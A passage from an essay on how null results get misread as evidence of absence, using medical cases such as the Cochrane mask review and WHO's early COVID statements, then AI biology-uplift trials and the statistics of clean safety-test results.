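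The Associated Press also reported that the change was not based on new intelligence. Analysts had looked at the existing evidence again and now leaned at least slightly the other way.

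## Medicine and public health: the phrase "no evidence"

In medicine, a null result can decide whether patients get a treatment, and statisticians have complained for decades about how researchers word such results. The best-known complaint is Altman and Bland's one-page article "Statistics notes: Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", published in the British medical journal *BMJ* in 1995.

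Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet: the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy, in which a doctor injects the veins to close them. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

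With only 100 patients, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time, so the trial would also have had about a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments were identical. A non-significant result was therefore about 95% probable either way, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1. The interval was more useful because it at least made differences above 20 points look unlikely.

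Altman and Bland's second example concerns streptokinase and similar drugs, which dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a significant effect, but a pooled analysis of all 24 found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors took a long time to appreciate this benefit because most of the individual trials looked like failures. Many of the 19 "negative" trials had been too small to detect it.

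Altman and Bland also worried about public dangers. They listed several topics on which people were then citing an absence of evidence, including the theory that antimony in cot mattresses caused sudden infant deaths and the possibility that people could catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") from cows. Seven months later, the British government announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new fatal brain disease in humans, which went on to kill more than 170 people in Britain. A government expert group rejected the mattress theory in 1998 after several years of investigation. In 1995 an official could have said "there is no clear evidence" about either. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears this to ask first whether there is any information at all, and then to look for an estimate of the effect and its interval.

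### How common the mistake is

Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a medical question. Philip Alderson and Iain Chalmers counted flat claims of "no difference" or "no effect" in the abstracts of its reviews from 2001 and 2002. *Claims of 'no difference' or 'no effect' in Cochrane* (Marson Smith, Ware and colleagues, 2020) repeated the count for 2017. A 2019 *Nature* article by Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane combined earlier surveys of five journals, mostly outside medicine. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) examined trials with non-significant main results in four leading medical journals. The newest count is *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025).

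| Count | What they read | Share that treated a null result as "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Alderson and Chalmers | 1,212 Cochrane abstracts, 2001–02 | 21% |
| Marson Smith and colleagues | 460 Cochrane abstracts, 2017 | 8% |
| Amrhein, Greenland and McShane | 791 articles in five journals | About half |
| Hemming and colleagues | 50 trial abstracts, 2017–20 | 56% |
| Murphy and colleagues | 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021 | 81% |

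The percentages vary so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Marson Smith and colleagues counted only two phrases, but found 71 other wordings that most of their six expert advisers considered unacceptable, such as "does not affect". They think reviewers have become more careful since 2001, but add that their own stricter methods may explain some of the fall. Murphy and colleagues also counted milder wordings, such as "X did not predict Y", and when an article had several statements, they picked the most revealing one. Their coders initially agreed only 79% of the time on whether a statement contained the mistake.

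Authors seldom mention that they could have missed something, and this is easier to agree on. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the psychology articles discussed this possibility, and Hemming and colleagues found that one abstract in 50 clearly called its result inconclusive.

Still, "no difference" is often a reasonable guess in medicine, even when researchers haven't justified it. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* covers 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The evidence for no effect was strong on average, though it varied widely and was generally stronger in larger trials. In 2021, six leading medical journals published 169 non-significant main results, and 154 of them fitted "no effect" better than the effect the researchers had planned to detect. But researchers often plan for an optimistically large effect,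 and these comparisons don't rule out a treatment half as good as they hoped, which could still be worth having.

A null result from one trial is also very different from having no trials. *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) reports that 376 of Cochrane's reviews, or 8.7%, included no studies in August 2010. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* reports that, in the year from February 2010, 494 of 852 reviews found too little evidence to support or refute a treatment. A doctor who hears that "Cochrane found no evidence" for a treatment might be hearing about either kind of review, or about one with dozens of good trials.

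### "No clear evidence" in January 2020

*Definitely Maybe*, a presentation for Cochrane reviewers, criticizes phrases such as "there is no clear evidence" as meaningless without further qualification. The World Health Organization (WHO) used this phrase about the new coronavirus in Wuhan. Its outbreak notice of 12 January, *COVID-19* (2020), reported no infections among health workers and "no clear evidence of human to human transmission". WHO added that it was "reassured" by the quality of China's investigations. Two days later it tweeted that the Chinese authorities' preliminary investigations had found no clear evidence of such transmission.

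At that point there were 41 confirmed cases, many of them linked to one seafood market, and Science Chronicle (2020) reported that health officials were monitoring 763 close contacts. This was a real search, but a weak one, because if a husband and wife both fell ill, one may have infected the other or both may have caught the virus at the market. For clear evidence, investigators needed patients who could only have caught it from another person. Health workers and patients with no known link to the market were promising groups to check. Doctors in Wuhan reported in the *Lancet* on 24 January that 14 of the first 41 patients had no such link. A later study of the first 425 patients counted seven health workers who had fallen ill by 11 January, so the statement about health workers was wrong, although the WHO was passing on what China had told it.

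The new virus was also related to the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, which both spread between people. Suppose an epidemiologist therefore thought there was a 70% chance that the new virus did too, and a 30% chance that, if it did, investigators would have clear evidence of this by 12 January. Hearing that they had none should have lowered the epidemiologist's estimate that the virus spread between people only from 70% to 62%.

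Some WHO officials were thinking along these lines. On 14 January, the day of the tweet, the WHO's technical lead, Maria Van Kerkhove, told reporters that there may already have been limited transmission, mainly within families. According to WHO's *Archived: WHO Timeline*, she added that this would not be surprising given experience with SARS and MERS. KFF's *WHO Warns Of ‘Limited’ Human-To-Human Transmission Of New Coronavirus In China* quotes a Reuters headline reporting from her briefing that the virus could spread and that the WHO was warning all hospitals. Business Insider cites a *Guardian* report that discomfort inside the WHO with her warnings prompted the tweet. People who read the Reuters story would have formed a very different impression of what the WHO thought that day from people who read the tweet.

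On 16 January the WHO tweeted that it could not rule out limited transmission, because some cases had no apparent link to the market. By 21 January its regional office called transmission "now very clear" (Medical Xpress, 2021). Two days later, the WHO's emergency committee reported that human-to-human transmission "is occurring", with each patient infecting an estimated 1.4 to 2.5 others (WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020)).

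Later readers often dropped the word "clear", and sometimes "evidence" too. A Fox News headline from that spring was *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission*. The tweet didn't say that, and it may have been a fair summary of what Chinese officials had told the WHO. But it left out how little they could have found by then and what WHO experts expected. A short addition such as "only 41 cases are confirmed, related viruses spread between people, and hospitals should assume this one does" would have led readers to take quite different precautions. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic, concluded in 2021 that officials should have applied the precautionary principle to the early evidence. That principle calls for acting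 against a serious danger before there is proof of it.

### "No evidence" of immunity in April 2020

Three months later the WHO used a similar phrase about a possible benefit. Some governments were considering "immunity passports" that would let people with antibodies to the virus travel or return to work. In its scientific brief of 24 April, *"Immunity passports" in the context of COVID-19* (2020), the WHO objected that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered and had antibodies were protected from a second infection.

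Most studies had found antibodies in people who had recovered, though some people had very low levels of the kind that neutralises the virus. BBC Science Focus' *Coronavirus* explains that nobody had yet studied whether the antibodies protected people from catching it again. The lack of evidence was therefore no reason to doubt that they did. Many infections leave people with some immunity, so there was good reason to expect the same here.

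The Axios headline *WHO warns against coronavirus "immunity passports"* (2020) made the purpose of the warning clear. Other headlines led with the missing evidence, such as WHYY's *‘No evidence’ that recovered COVID-19 patients are immune, WHO says*. From a headline like that, a frightened reader could easily conclude that recovering from COVID-19 gave no protection and that a vaccine might not work either.

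The WHO tried to correct this within a day. It acknowledged that its tweets had "caused some concern" (UN News, 2020) and said it expected most infected people to develop an antibody response giving "some level of protection". The agency had believed nearly the opposite of what many readers understood. "No evidence" was a poor answer to both of the questions that had become mixed up: whether infection gives people any protection, which was probable, and whether an antibody test is reliable enough to certify someone as safe to travel, which nobody knew. In 2021, researchers following British hospital workers found that those who had already had the virus were about 84% less likely to catch it over the following months.

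### The Cochrane review of masks

In January 2023, Cochrane published an updated review of ways to slow the spread of respiratory viruses. Tom Jefferson and his co-authors pooled trials that compared wearing medical masks in the community with not wearing them. In the six trials with data on laboratory-confirmed infections, the risk ratio was 1.01, meaning that people in the mask groups were 1% more likely to be infected. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1.42, or from 28% fewer infections to 42% more. In the nine trials with data on illness judged by symptoms, the risk ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.09.

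The reviewers wrote in the abstract that wearing masks "probably makes little or no difference" to either outcome. In an interview, Jefferson went further: "There is just no evidence that they make any difference. Full stop." Many commentators then reported that masks don't work. Lee suggests in *Publisher says anti-maskers misrepresent study* that one of them was Bret Stephens, who wrote a *New York Times* column that February about mask mandates.

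Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, replied in March with the *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023). She called "masks don't work" an "inaccurate and misleading interpretation" of the review. She wrote that the review had examined whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. In the trial with the most weight in the community results, 42.3% of people in the mask group wore masks, compared with 13.3% in the control group.

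Suppose a mask cuts its wearer's risk by 30% and protects nobody else. With those rates of use, the mask group would have only about 9% fewer infections than the control group. An interval from 0.72 to 1.42 is consistent with both that reduction and no effect. The trials are more relevant to an official deciding whether to run a mask campaign than to someone deciding whether to wear a mask on a train, because the official would want to know the effect of promoting masks to everyone, including people who ignore the advice.

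Soares-Weiser also apologised for the review's plain-language summary, which said "We are uncertain whether wearing masks or N95/P2 respirators helps". This was more cautious than the abstract, which said that masks probably make little difference. The two passages don't agree very well, and a reader could quote one or the other to argue either side.

Jefferson's defenders rightly objected that Soares-Weiser had singled out a review that followed the house style. Between November 2022 and March 2023, Cochrane published 20 reviews with moderate- or high-certainty evidence in which a central result was not significant, and 19 of them described it in similar terms to the mask review. However, this is as much a criticism of the house style as a defense of the mask review, because similar wording was used for narrow confidence intervals and for intervals wide enough to contain a useful benefit,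 including the one for masks. *Cochrane U-turn on masks*, a post in the newsletter *Trust the Evidence* that takes Jefferson's side, accuses Soares-Weiser of undermining the review under outside pressure. In June 2024, after discussions with the reviewers, Cochrane stopped seeking changes to the abstract or the summary.

### GRADE's standard sentences

The phrase "probably makes little or no difference" comes from GRADE, a system that Cochrane and many writers of medical guidelines use to rate evidence. Reviewers normally start by rating evidence from randomised trials as "high" certainty and then lower the rating for problems such as bias, conflicting results or a wide interval. In guidance from 2020, Nancy Santesso and colleagues matched each level of certainty and size of effect to a sentence. For a drug meant to prevent deaths, the sentences look roughly like this:

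| Certainty | The drug seems to work | The drug seems to do little |
|---|---|---|
| High | It reduces deaths | It makes little to no difference to deaths |
| Moderate | It probably reduces deaths | It probably makes little to no difference to deaths |
| Low | It may reduce deaths | It may make little to no difference to deaths |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about its effect on deaths | The evidence is very uncertain about its effect on deaths |

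The bottom row is the most useful for avoiding false reassurance. When the evidence is very poor, reviewers don't report a direction, so readers are less likely to conclude that there is no effect. The wording in the row above, "may make little to no difference", is riskier because a hurried reader may remember only "no difference". It means that the best estimate is close to zero but the evidence is weak, so the true effect could be substantially different.

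Under GRADE's rules, the mask review could have given its result for laboratory-confirmed infections a lower certainty rating, because the confidence interval included both a worthwhile benefit and a serious harm. The phrase "may make little to no difference" would then have fitted the result better than "probably makes little to no difference".

Santesso and colleagues consulted 80 people at workshops and surveyed 110 people who write or use reviews. More than 60% found the sentences for high, moderate and low certainty acceptable. This shows that specialists were willing to use the sentences, not that readers understand them. An earlier trial by Santesso's team, published in 2015, came closer to testing understanding. Members of the public in five countries read either a standard Cochrane summary or a new format with standardised statements and a table of results. With the new format, 53%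 understood the benefits, the harms and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18% for the old one. But the new format changed several things at once, so the wording may account for only part of the improvement.

GRADE's sentences also don't distinguish between the ways evidence can be missing. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a 2026 review of liquorice compounds in cancer treatment, uses separate labels for something its search did not identify, something a particular study did not report, and something researchers could test but have not. It dates the first kind of statement and notes that a single earlier paper would prove it wrong. If the WHO had labelled its claim about immunity "testable but not yet tested", it might not have needed to issue a clarification the next day.

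### Equivalence tests

Sometimes researchers want to show that there is no important difference, for example when they hope to replace a treatment with one that is cheaper or less invasive, as a BMJ blog post explains. They then need evidence of absence. An ordinary significance test cannot provide it, because such a test can only count against the hypothesis of no effect (Halsey, 2025, *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*).

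Researchers use an equivalence test to show that any difference is too small to matter. Before seeing the data, they fix the *margin*, the largest difference they would consider negligible. They claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

The ORBITA trial, which Hemming and colleagues discuss, is a good example, although it was not designed as an equivalence trial. Patients with angina, chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries, had either a procedure to open an artery or a placebo procedure. The researchers had hoped to find that opening the artery let patients exercise for 30 seconds longer. They found an average gain of 16.6 seconds (95% interval −8.9 to 42.0) and concluded that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than the placebo.

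ORBITA fails the equivalence test with a margin of 30 seconds in either direction because its interval extends to 42 seconds. The interval reaches about 25 seconds on each side of the estimate. Four times as many patients would roughly halve that distance, to 12.7 seconds. Two hypothetical trials of that size illustrate the possible results.

| Trial | Average gain | 95% interval | Significant? | Within 30 seconds either way? |
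|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBITA | 16.6 s | −8.9 to 42.0 s | No | No |
| Four times larger, same gain | 16.6 s | 3.9 to 29.3 s | Yes | Yes |
| Four times larger, smaller gain | 2.0 s | −10.7 to 14.7 s | No | Yes |

In the second row, the researchers would have found a real effect and also shown that it was probably too small to matter. ORBITA and the third trial would both report "no significant difference", but only the third would have good evidence that there was no important one. (Many researchers use a 90% interval for equivalence tests, because they test each end separately at the 5% level. ORBITA's would run from about −5 to 38 seconds, so it would still fail.)

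The possibility that ORBITA left open was worth taking seriously. In 2023 the same group reported a second trial, in which the procedure increased exercise time by about a minute in patients who had stopped taking their angina drugs. These patients differed enough from those in ORBITA that the result does not prove the first conclusion wrong, but a doctor who had taken "did not increase" literally would not have expected it.

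Researchers have to fix the margin in advance because otherwise they could choose one to suit the result. If the ORBITA team had looked at its interval and then picked a margin of 45 seconds, it could have declared the procedure equivalent to a placebo. Statistical methods can't determine what the margin should be, so someone has to decide how many seconds of exercise matter to a patient or, in a trial of AI assistance in biology, how much extra help for a novice would be dangerous.

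A margin also does not guarantee honest reporting. In a *noninferiority trial*, researchers use only one side of the margin, to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than the old one. In *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology*, Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) examined 52 cancer trials that did not show this and found misleading reporting in 75% of them.

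## Trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, now beat most specialists on many written biology tests. Researchers study whether LLMs would help someone make a biological weapon by giving the same task to people with and without AI. They measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they already have. Most of these trials have been small, and several had null results that people later repeated as "AI does not help".

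### RAND and OpenAI in early 2024

The first well-known trial came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked twelve teams of three researchers to play attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two unnamed LLMs. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours per person. Eight experts in biology or security then rated how feasible each plan was, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws).

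The estimate of each model's effect thus came from comparing four teams that had the model with four that had only the internet. Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher (P = 0.87), and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower (P = 0.25). A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, so chance could easily explain both results. But these P values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −1.3 to +1.6 points for the first model and −1.5 to +0.4 for the second. The study therefore did not rule out that the first model raised scores by about 1.5 points, which could matter a great deal on a nine-point scale.

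Mouton and colleagues nevertheless began their key findings by stating that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier as assistive tools". This is a claim about what the models could do, whereas the trial compared what a few teams did with them. A better argument for it is that no team, with or without AI, wrote a plan that the experts thought likely to succeed. However, the models had refused many of the teams' requests. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that the researchers added a team with a lot of experience of LLMs, which scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. One team is not much evidence, but its score suggests that the others had not got everything they could out of the models. (Researchers call the effort to bring out what a model can do *elicitation*.)

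The second key finding was more careful. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they "did not measure the distance" between what the models could do and what an attacker would need. That distance could have been large or very small.

Other versions of the result left this out. RAND's abstract states that the models "did not measurably change the risk", so readers can at least tell that the result depends on measurement. Walsh quotes the press release's conclusion that LLMs "do not increase the risk" and calls it a possible overstatement because the study covered only planning. The news site DailyAI wrote that "ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google", although RAND had not said which models it tested.

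Less than two years later, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which has nearly the opposite headline. It warns that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. Both headlines could be right, because models improved a great deal between the two papers. But the 2025 paper argues partly from the case of an extremist who made explosives, which does not measure uplift either.

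OpenAI published its own study in the same month as RAND's 2024 report. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of them access to GPT-4. The model raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", but an average gain doesn't establish the upper bound that "at most" implies.

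Critics mainly objected to OpenAI's threshold for significance. Researchers who make many comparisons are more likely to find a significant one by chance, so OpenAI required stronger evidence for each. According to Walsh, the results would have been significant without this correction. The correction reduces false alarms but makes researchers more likely to miss a real danger. Readers who know the size of the gain and its confidence interval can largely ignore the dispute.

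### The Active Site trial

Someone with a good plan still has to do the laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five low-risk tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

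Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If two more people with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

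The AI group did better on other measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success on this task was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it.

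Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is somewhat less trustworthy than their main result, but it uses much more of the data.

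### How much the main result tells

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. When planning the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. If so, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

These figures imply that AI would roughly triple the *odds* of success (successes divided by failures). But since only 6.6% succeeded without AI, tripling the odds would have raised the rate to about 17%, so the trial would have had to detect a difference of 11 percentage points instead of 22. Hong and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered and calculate that it had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds and 36% power to detect a doubling.

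A non-significant result from an underpowered trial is still evidence. The result would be non-significant about 95% of the time if AI made no difference, 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and 27% of the time if AI tripled them. The likelihood ratio relative to no effect is therefore 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, for a doubling and 0.27/0.95, or 0.28, for a tripling. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should now give the doubling a 40% probability. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%.

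This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant. It would give the same answer if nine people with AI had succeeded instead of four, because that would not have been significant either. The actual counts are more informative, with four people with AI and five without it completing the core tasks. Given nine successes in total, the probability of exactly this split is about 25% if AI makes no difference, 10.5% if it doubles the odds of success and 4% if it triples them.

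| Effect of AI on the odds of success | Completion rate with AI | Likelihood ratio from "not significant" | Likelihood ratio from the actual split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Doubles them | 12.3% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Triples them | 17.4% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple a beginner's odds, and weaker evidence that they did not double them. The results for individual tasks and steps suggest a small benefit.

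The trial is better evidence about how hard the work is than about how much AI helps. Only nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks, which suggests a completion rate of about 3% to 11% for similar people in the same conditions. Experts had disagreed widely about how hard the work is, and this result is informative even without knowing what AI contributed.

### Lack of skill or bad advice

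Readers of the trial disagreed about why AI had not helped more. Some thought the result confirmed the importance of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people gain only by doing the work. If so, better models may not help beginners much. Others thought the models were not good enough yet, which would mean the result could soon be out of date.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before any practical work, a step they could do entirely on a computer. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

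But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had made workable choices in their final attempt, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%. They also found that advice from mid-2025 models had contained serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

This is a good reason not to treat the trial as evidence of a permanent barrier. It doesn't prove that newer models would raise the completion rate, since people who avoid one mistake may fail at the next step. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warned a few days earlier, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory.

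### How people worded the result

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" beginners' success at complex laboratory work, although people with AI did modestly better. Readers have to guess what "substantially" means. The top of the interval for the core tasks is a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, which most people would call substantial. To support the abstract's wording, they would have needed something like an equivalence test, but they had designed the trial to detect a benefit.

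The abstract also omits the problem with statistical power. In the discussion, Hong and colleagues write that AI "did not improve completion" of the core tasks, but add in the same sentence that the low number of successes limits how informative this result is. The figures of 36% and 73% come later, among the limitations. Most people who read only the abstract won't work out from its completion rates that few participants succeeded.

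Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post for a wider audience, is clearer. It reports "no statistically significant difference" and notes that the intervals are wide and that one or two lucky participants could change the result. It concludes that there is "some confidence there was not a large effect". This conclusion is about as strong as the main result supports, and a reader without statistical training can understand it.

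Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote that AI showed signs of helping with individual steps but "did not produce a significant effect on end-to-end success". Righetti calls the result "very informative" because it surprised most experts and established how well beginners do without AI. The second reason is better, because a surprising result can still be weak evidence, as a surprising opinion poll of 50 voters would be. Righetti adds that trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, partly because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never gave the models a picture.

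Later papers report different parts of the result. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, reports no significant overall uplift and mentions that frequent failure in both groups reduced the trial's power. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, mentions the modest gains in intermediate progress but not the low power. Rodriguez and colleagues give far more detail than either, but by asking in their title why LLMs "didn't" help, they take for granted that the LLMs had no effect.

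One forum user who reviewed the research on uplift wrote that neither group completed all the core tasks, although nine people did. The user also concluded that any uplift for novices is too small to be dangerous, but the trial did not measure that. Another user reported the numbers correctly and warned that little uplift for novices does not mean little risk, because experts are likely to benefit from AI first. A third replied that there are far more novices than experts, so a small gain for novices might matter more.

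The technology site Quantum Zeitgeist chose the most impressive number for its headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. The article reports that there was no significant overall improvement. But the headline leaves out the 55% who succeeded at the same task without AI, so it makes the models look responsible for nearly all of the success.

Two sentences are enough for an accurate headline finding:

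In a 2025 trial, 4 of 77 beginners with AI and 5 of 76 with only the internet completed three core laboratory tasks. Because so few finished, AI could have reduced the completion rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The AI group got further on most steps, which suggests a modest benefit from mid-2025 models, but the trial did not test newer models or experienced users.

### How forecasters changed their minds

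The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the trial's results, and later asked how the results had changed their view of the danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
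|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, after learning the results of the trial, 65 of the 77 answered again. Their median estimate had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it.

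Parry and colleagues write in their summary that "most forecasters" slightly lowered their estimates, but only 26 of 65 (40%) did. The typical respondent made no change. The median estimate still fell because enough of the forecasters who had been above it lowered theirs.

A small reduction seems about right. The trial provided evidence against a large effect from mid-2025 models and showed that the work is harder for beginners than most respondents had thought. Both findings are reasons to worry less about an attack by an amateur. But the question was about 2028, when people will have better models, and it also covered accidents and attacks by experts, which the trial did not examine.

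Respondents' answers about a different result provide another check on the estimates. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. As in Yudkowsky's argument about absent evidence, the initial estimate should be an average of the estimates that would follow each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result. If the only possible results were the imagined one, leading to 0.7%, and the actual one, leading to 0.2%, an initial estimate of 0.3% would make sense for someone who gave the imagined result a 20% chance. The check is rough because the imagined trial used newer models and medians are not one person's beliefs, but it suggests that the respondents did not overreact to the actual result.

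Their predictions about future trials are harder to defend. After learning the results, their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and only 11% in 2030. Half of them forecast between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. They seem to have stayed close to the number they had just seen, and they answered before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models had stopped making some of the mistakes that held participants back. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial results do not fully explain why they agreed more closely.

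### Tests on a screen and a later trial

A week after Hong and colleagues released their paper, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a large positive effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

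*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the AI group still got most answers wrong. That is a useful correction to the multiple, but the problems were very hard. According to Scale AI, a company that worked on the study, novices with AI did better than trained experts on several of the tests. Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that LLMs "significantly empower novices". As with a null result, readers may take the statistical term "significantly" to mean "enough to matter". Whether the improvement matters for an attack depends on whether difficulty with such problems is what holds attackers back.

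The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues measured answers to questions, while Hong and colleagues measured hands-on laboratory work, and AI could help a great deal with the first and only a little with the second. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws this conclusion cautiously. But the studies also differed in their participants, time limits and scoring, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 does not isolate the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work.

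Concluding from a count of null results that AI usually doesn't help would repeat the mistake that doctors made with the small trials of clot-dissolving drugs. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists RAND's study, two by Anthropic with 30 and eight people, and Active Site's trial as finding no significant uplift or no evidence of it. A pilot with ten people found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it. The same list includes Zhang's result and another Anthropic trial, in which people with two 2025 models scored 2.53 and 1.70 times as high as those without. Pooling these studies would also be difficult, because they tested different models on different tasks.

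A trial from November 2026 produced little data but was used to support a firm conclusion. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, the company's new model, and ten used Kimi K3, an already available Chinese model. No group used the internet alone, so the trial could compare the two models but could not measure uplift from either.

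Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users 6.6. Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference not significant, then writes that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" to beginners. This is the strongest claim in that part of the report, though "we can only conclude" makes it sound modest. The company could have concluded that most participants failed with either model, and that it could not tell whether they would have done better or worse without one.

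One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, which is sensible when comparing averages. But one capable attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a government should be especially interested in that score. With only ten people in each group, the trial cannot show whether one in three users or one in a hundred would do so well.

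## Safety tests in which a model does nothing harmful

Testing a model directly is much cheaper than running a trial with people, so testers can collect far more data. They send the model hundreds or thousands of requests for something harmful, and a person or another model grades the answers. If no answer is graded harmful, the testers have a *clean result*, which they may report as, for example, "no harmful outputs were observed".

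A report that a model did nothing harmful could be based on ten prompts or ten thousand. Models' outputs are also partly random, so a model that refuses a request today may comply with it tomorrow. Testers see only a sample of a model's behavior, and a sample with no harmful responses is compatible with a range of failure rates.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of prompts, and each answer is independent of the others. The model passes one prompt with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

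(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

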